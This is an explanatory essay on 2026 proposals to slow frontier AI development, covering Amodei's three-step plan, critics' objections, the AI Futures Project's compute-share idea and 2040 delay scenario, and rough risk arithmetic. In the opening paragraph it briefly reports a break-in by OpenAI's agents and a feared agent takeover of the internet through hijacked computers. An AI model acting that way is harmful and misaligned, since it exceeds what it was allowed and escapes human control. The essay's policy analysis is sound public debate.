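Pacing the frontier is the 2026 term for deliberately slowing capability gains at the leading AI companies. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had come to support this because of AI's growing role in AI research and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

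Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because people had no good way to use the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Ord's point about nearsightedness is much the same. Current models are far better to study, and Amodei believes that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

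His plan has three steps, with very different lead times. Companies would first give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

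Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI and said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Governments were less willing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Their responses matter most for the third step, which no company can take alone.

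In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This objection is about who has the authority to slow AI down, so someone who shares it could still want governments to impose stricter limits than Amodei does.

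By November the government had moved somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. This partly answers Karpf. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

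Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts it would be strong enough. He thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and he says Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The easiest step in Amodei's plan has therefore begun quickly but fallen short, and the harder steps depend on evaluators being able to check what companies do.

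*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests a method that the United States could use alone. The government could make companies devote set shares of their computing power to outside customers and to safety research, leaving less for making AI more capable. A 100% share for customers would in effect be a pause. Officials could adjust the shares as the evidence changed, which would make a false alarm easier to correct. But the method would not slow companies in other countries.

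### A delay until 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer delay. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Axios' *First look* describes the main proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and can see that their rivals are doing the same. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Rodriguez and Cox say people would use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread power more widely and keep their decisions reversible. The plan would ban runaway intelligence explosions, yet its authors expect the economy to roughly double every year during the slowdown. If they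 are right, the delay would cost much less than a halt to all AI progress.

One advantage of the plan when the date is uncertain is that its limits would seldom matter if superintelligence turned out to be far off anyway. Its weakness is the time needed to reach an agreement, since a treaty that took three years to negotiate would come too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the authors now expect. Temporary limits within the United States could give negotiators more time, though American officials might not accept them without a similar promise from China.

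Verification would also have to work for a decade. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to know what researchers run inside them. A small group might discover a method that needs much less computing power. Kokotajlo admits that governments may not listen, but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good.

### Whether a few years would matter

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that slowing down would achieve much. He argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, AI will eventually reach the level that starts one. Halving the rate of progress would move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent it, and that people might agree to slow down but would never agree to stop. Safety researchers would fall behind as soon as the explosion began, so he sees the extra years as little more than time to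 spend with loved ones.

His dates are about right for a slowdown by half, but a few extra years could be very useful to anyone with a measure to finish. In the three-year example, if all leading developers halved their pace today, they would make only a year and a half of progress at the old rate before the measure was ready. The chance that the measure is ready in time would rise from 70% to 85%, or to 80% if the developers took a year to agree on the slowdown. This large gain would apply to every other measure with a similar lead time.

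Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra time also reduces the danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's models. Two more years would lower the risk to about 16%. If researchers could remove 30% a year because they had better models to study, it would fall to about 10%. Smith would be right if safety research made no progress until superintelligence existed, but Amodei's argument about today's models gives some reason to expect progress before then.

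Smith's argument is stronger once an explosion has begun. If the explosion packs ten years of progress into one, halving the speed gives people only one more year. A limit of two years' worth of progress per year would instead spread the same advances over five years. The limits that Amodei and Chan et al. discuss would be more useful in this form, provided somebody could measure progress well enough to enforce them and they were ready before the explosion began.

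Plan A would gain ten years rather than two or five. It requires a decade-long ban on runaway self-improvement, which may be almost as hard to maintain as the complete halt that Smith considers impossible. Smith also argues that even steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If so, people should favour preparations that would still be useful without an explosion, such as defences against engineered diseases and oversight of powerful AI systems.

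### What each side could accept

People who disagree about the date could still support some of the same measures. The table gives a likely answer for each of the five positions, although people within each group differ.

| Position | Reporting rules and outside auditors | Limits prepared now, used if AI crosses a threshold | Slowing down now | Delaying superintelligence until 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
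| The explosion is near | Yes | Yes, if they can be ready soon enough | Often yes | Some do, including the AI Futures Project |
| Nobody can know the date | Yes | Yes, but not enough alone | Yes | Yes, though some want a complete halt |
| There is more time | Yes | Yes, if the threshold is well supported | Probably not | Probably not |
| Superintelligence should come sooner | Yes, if they cause little delay | Perhaps, for a short pause before launch | Usually not | Only if the risk is very high |
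| Talk of urgency distorts priorities | Yes, if companies do not choose the auditors | Yes, with public control and an expiry date | Divided | Divided |

Reporting rules have the widest appeal because each group could use the information. People who expect an intelligence explosion soon want early warning. Naam wants better data from Anthropic and could use it to show that the feedback loop is weak. Critics of the companies could check claims that now come mainly from people with a financial stake in AI. To satisfy these critics, the rules would also have to cover present harms, such as military uses of AI.

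Someone who favors speed could accept limits that apply only near the end of AI development. Bostrom's strategy ends with a pause, which has to be prepared in advance. Even a long delay can be consistent with his models if the starting risk is high.

People would disagree mainly about the threshold for triggering limits prepared in advance. Someone who expects a slow takeoff might want governments to wait until AI has completed several months of research without help. Kokotajlo would consider that far too late. But the two could agree on what to measure and have inspectors ready, then argue about the threshold as evidence comes in.
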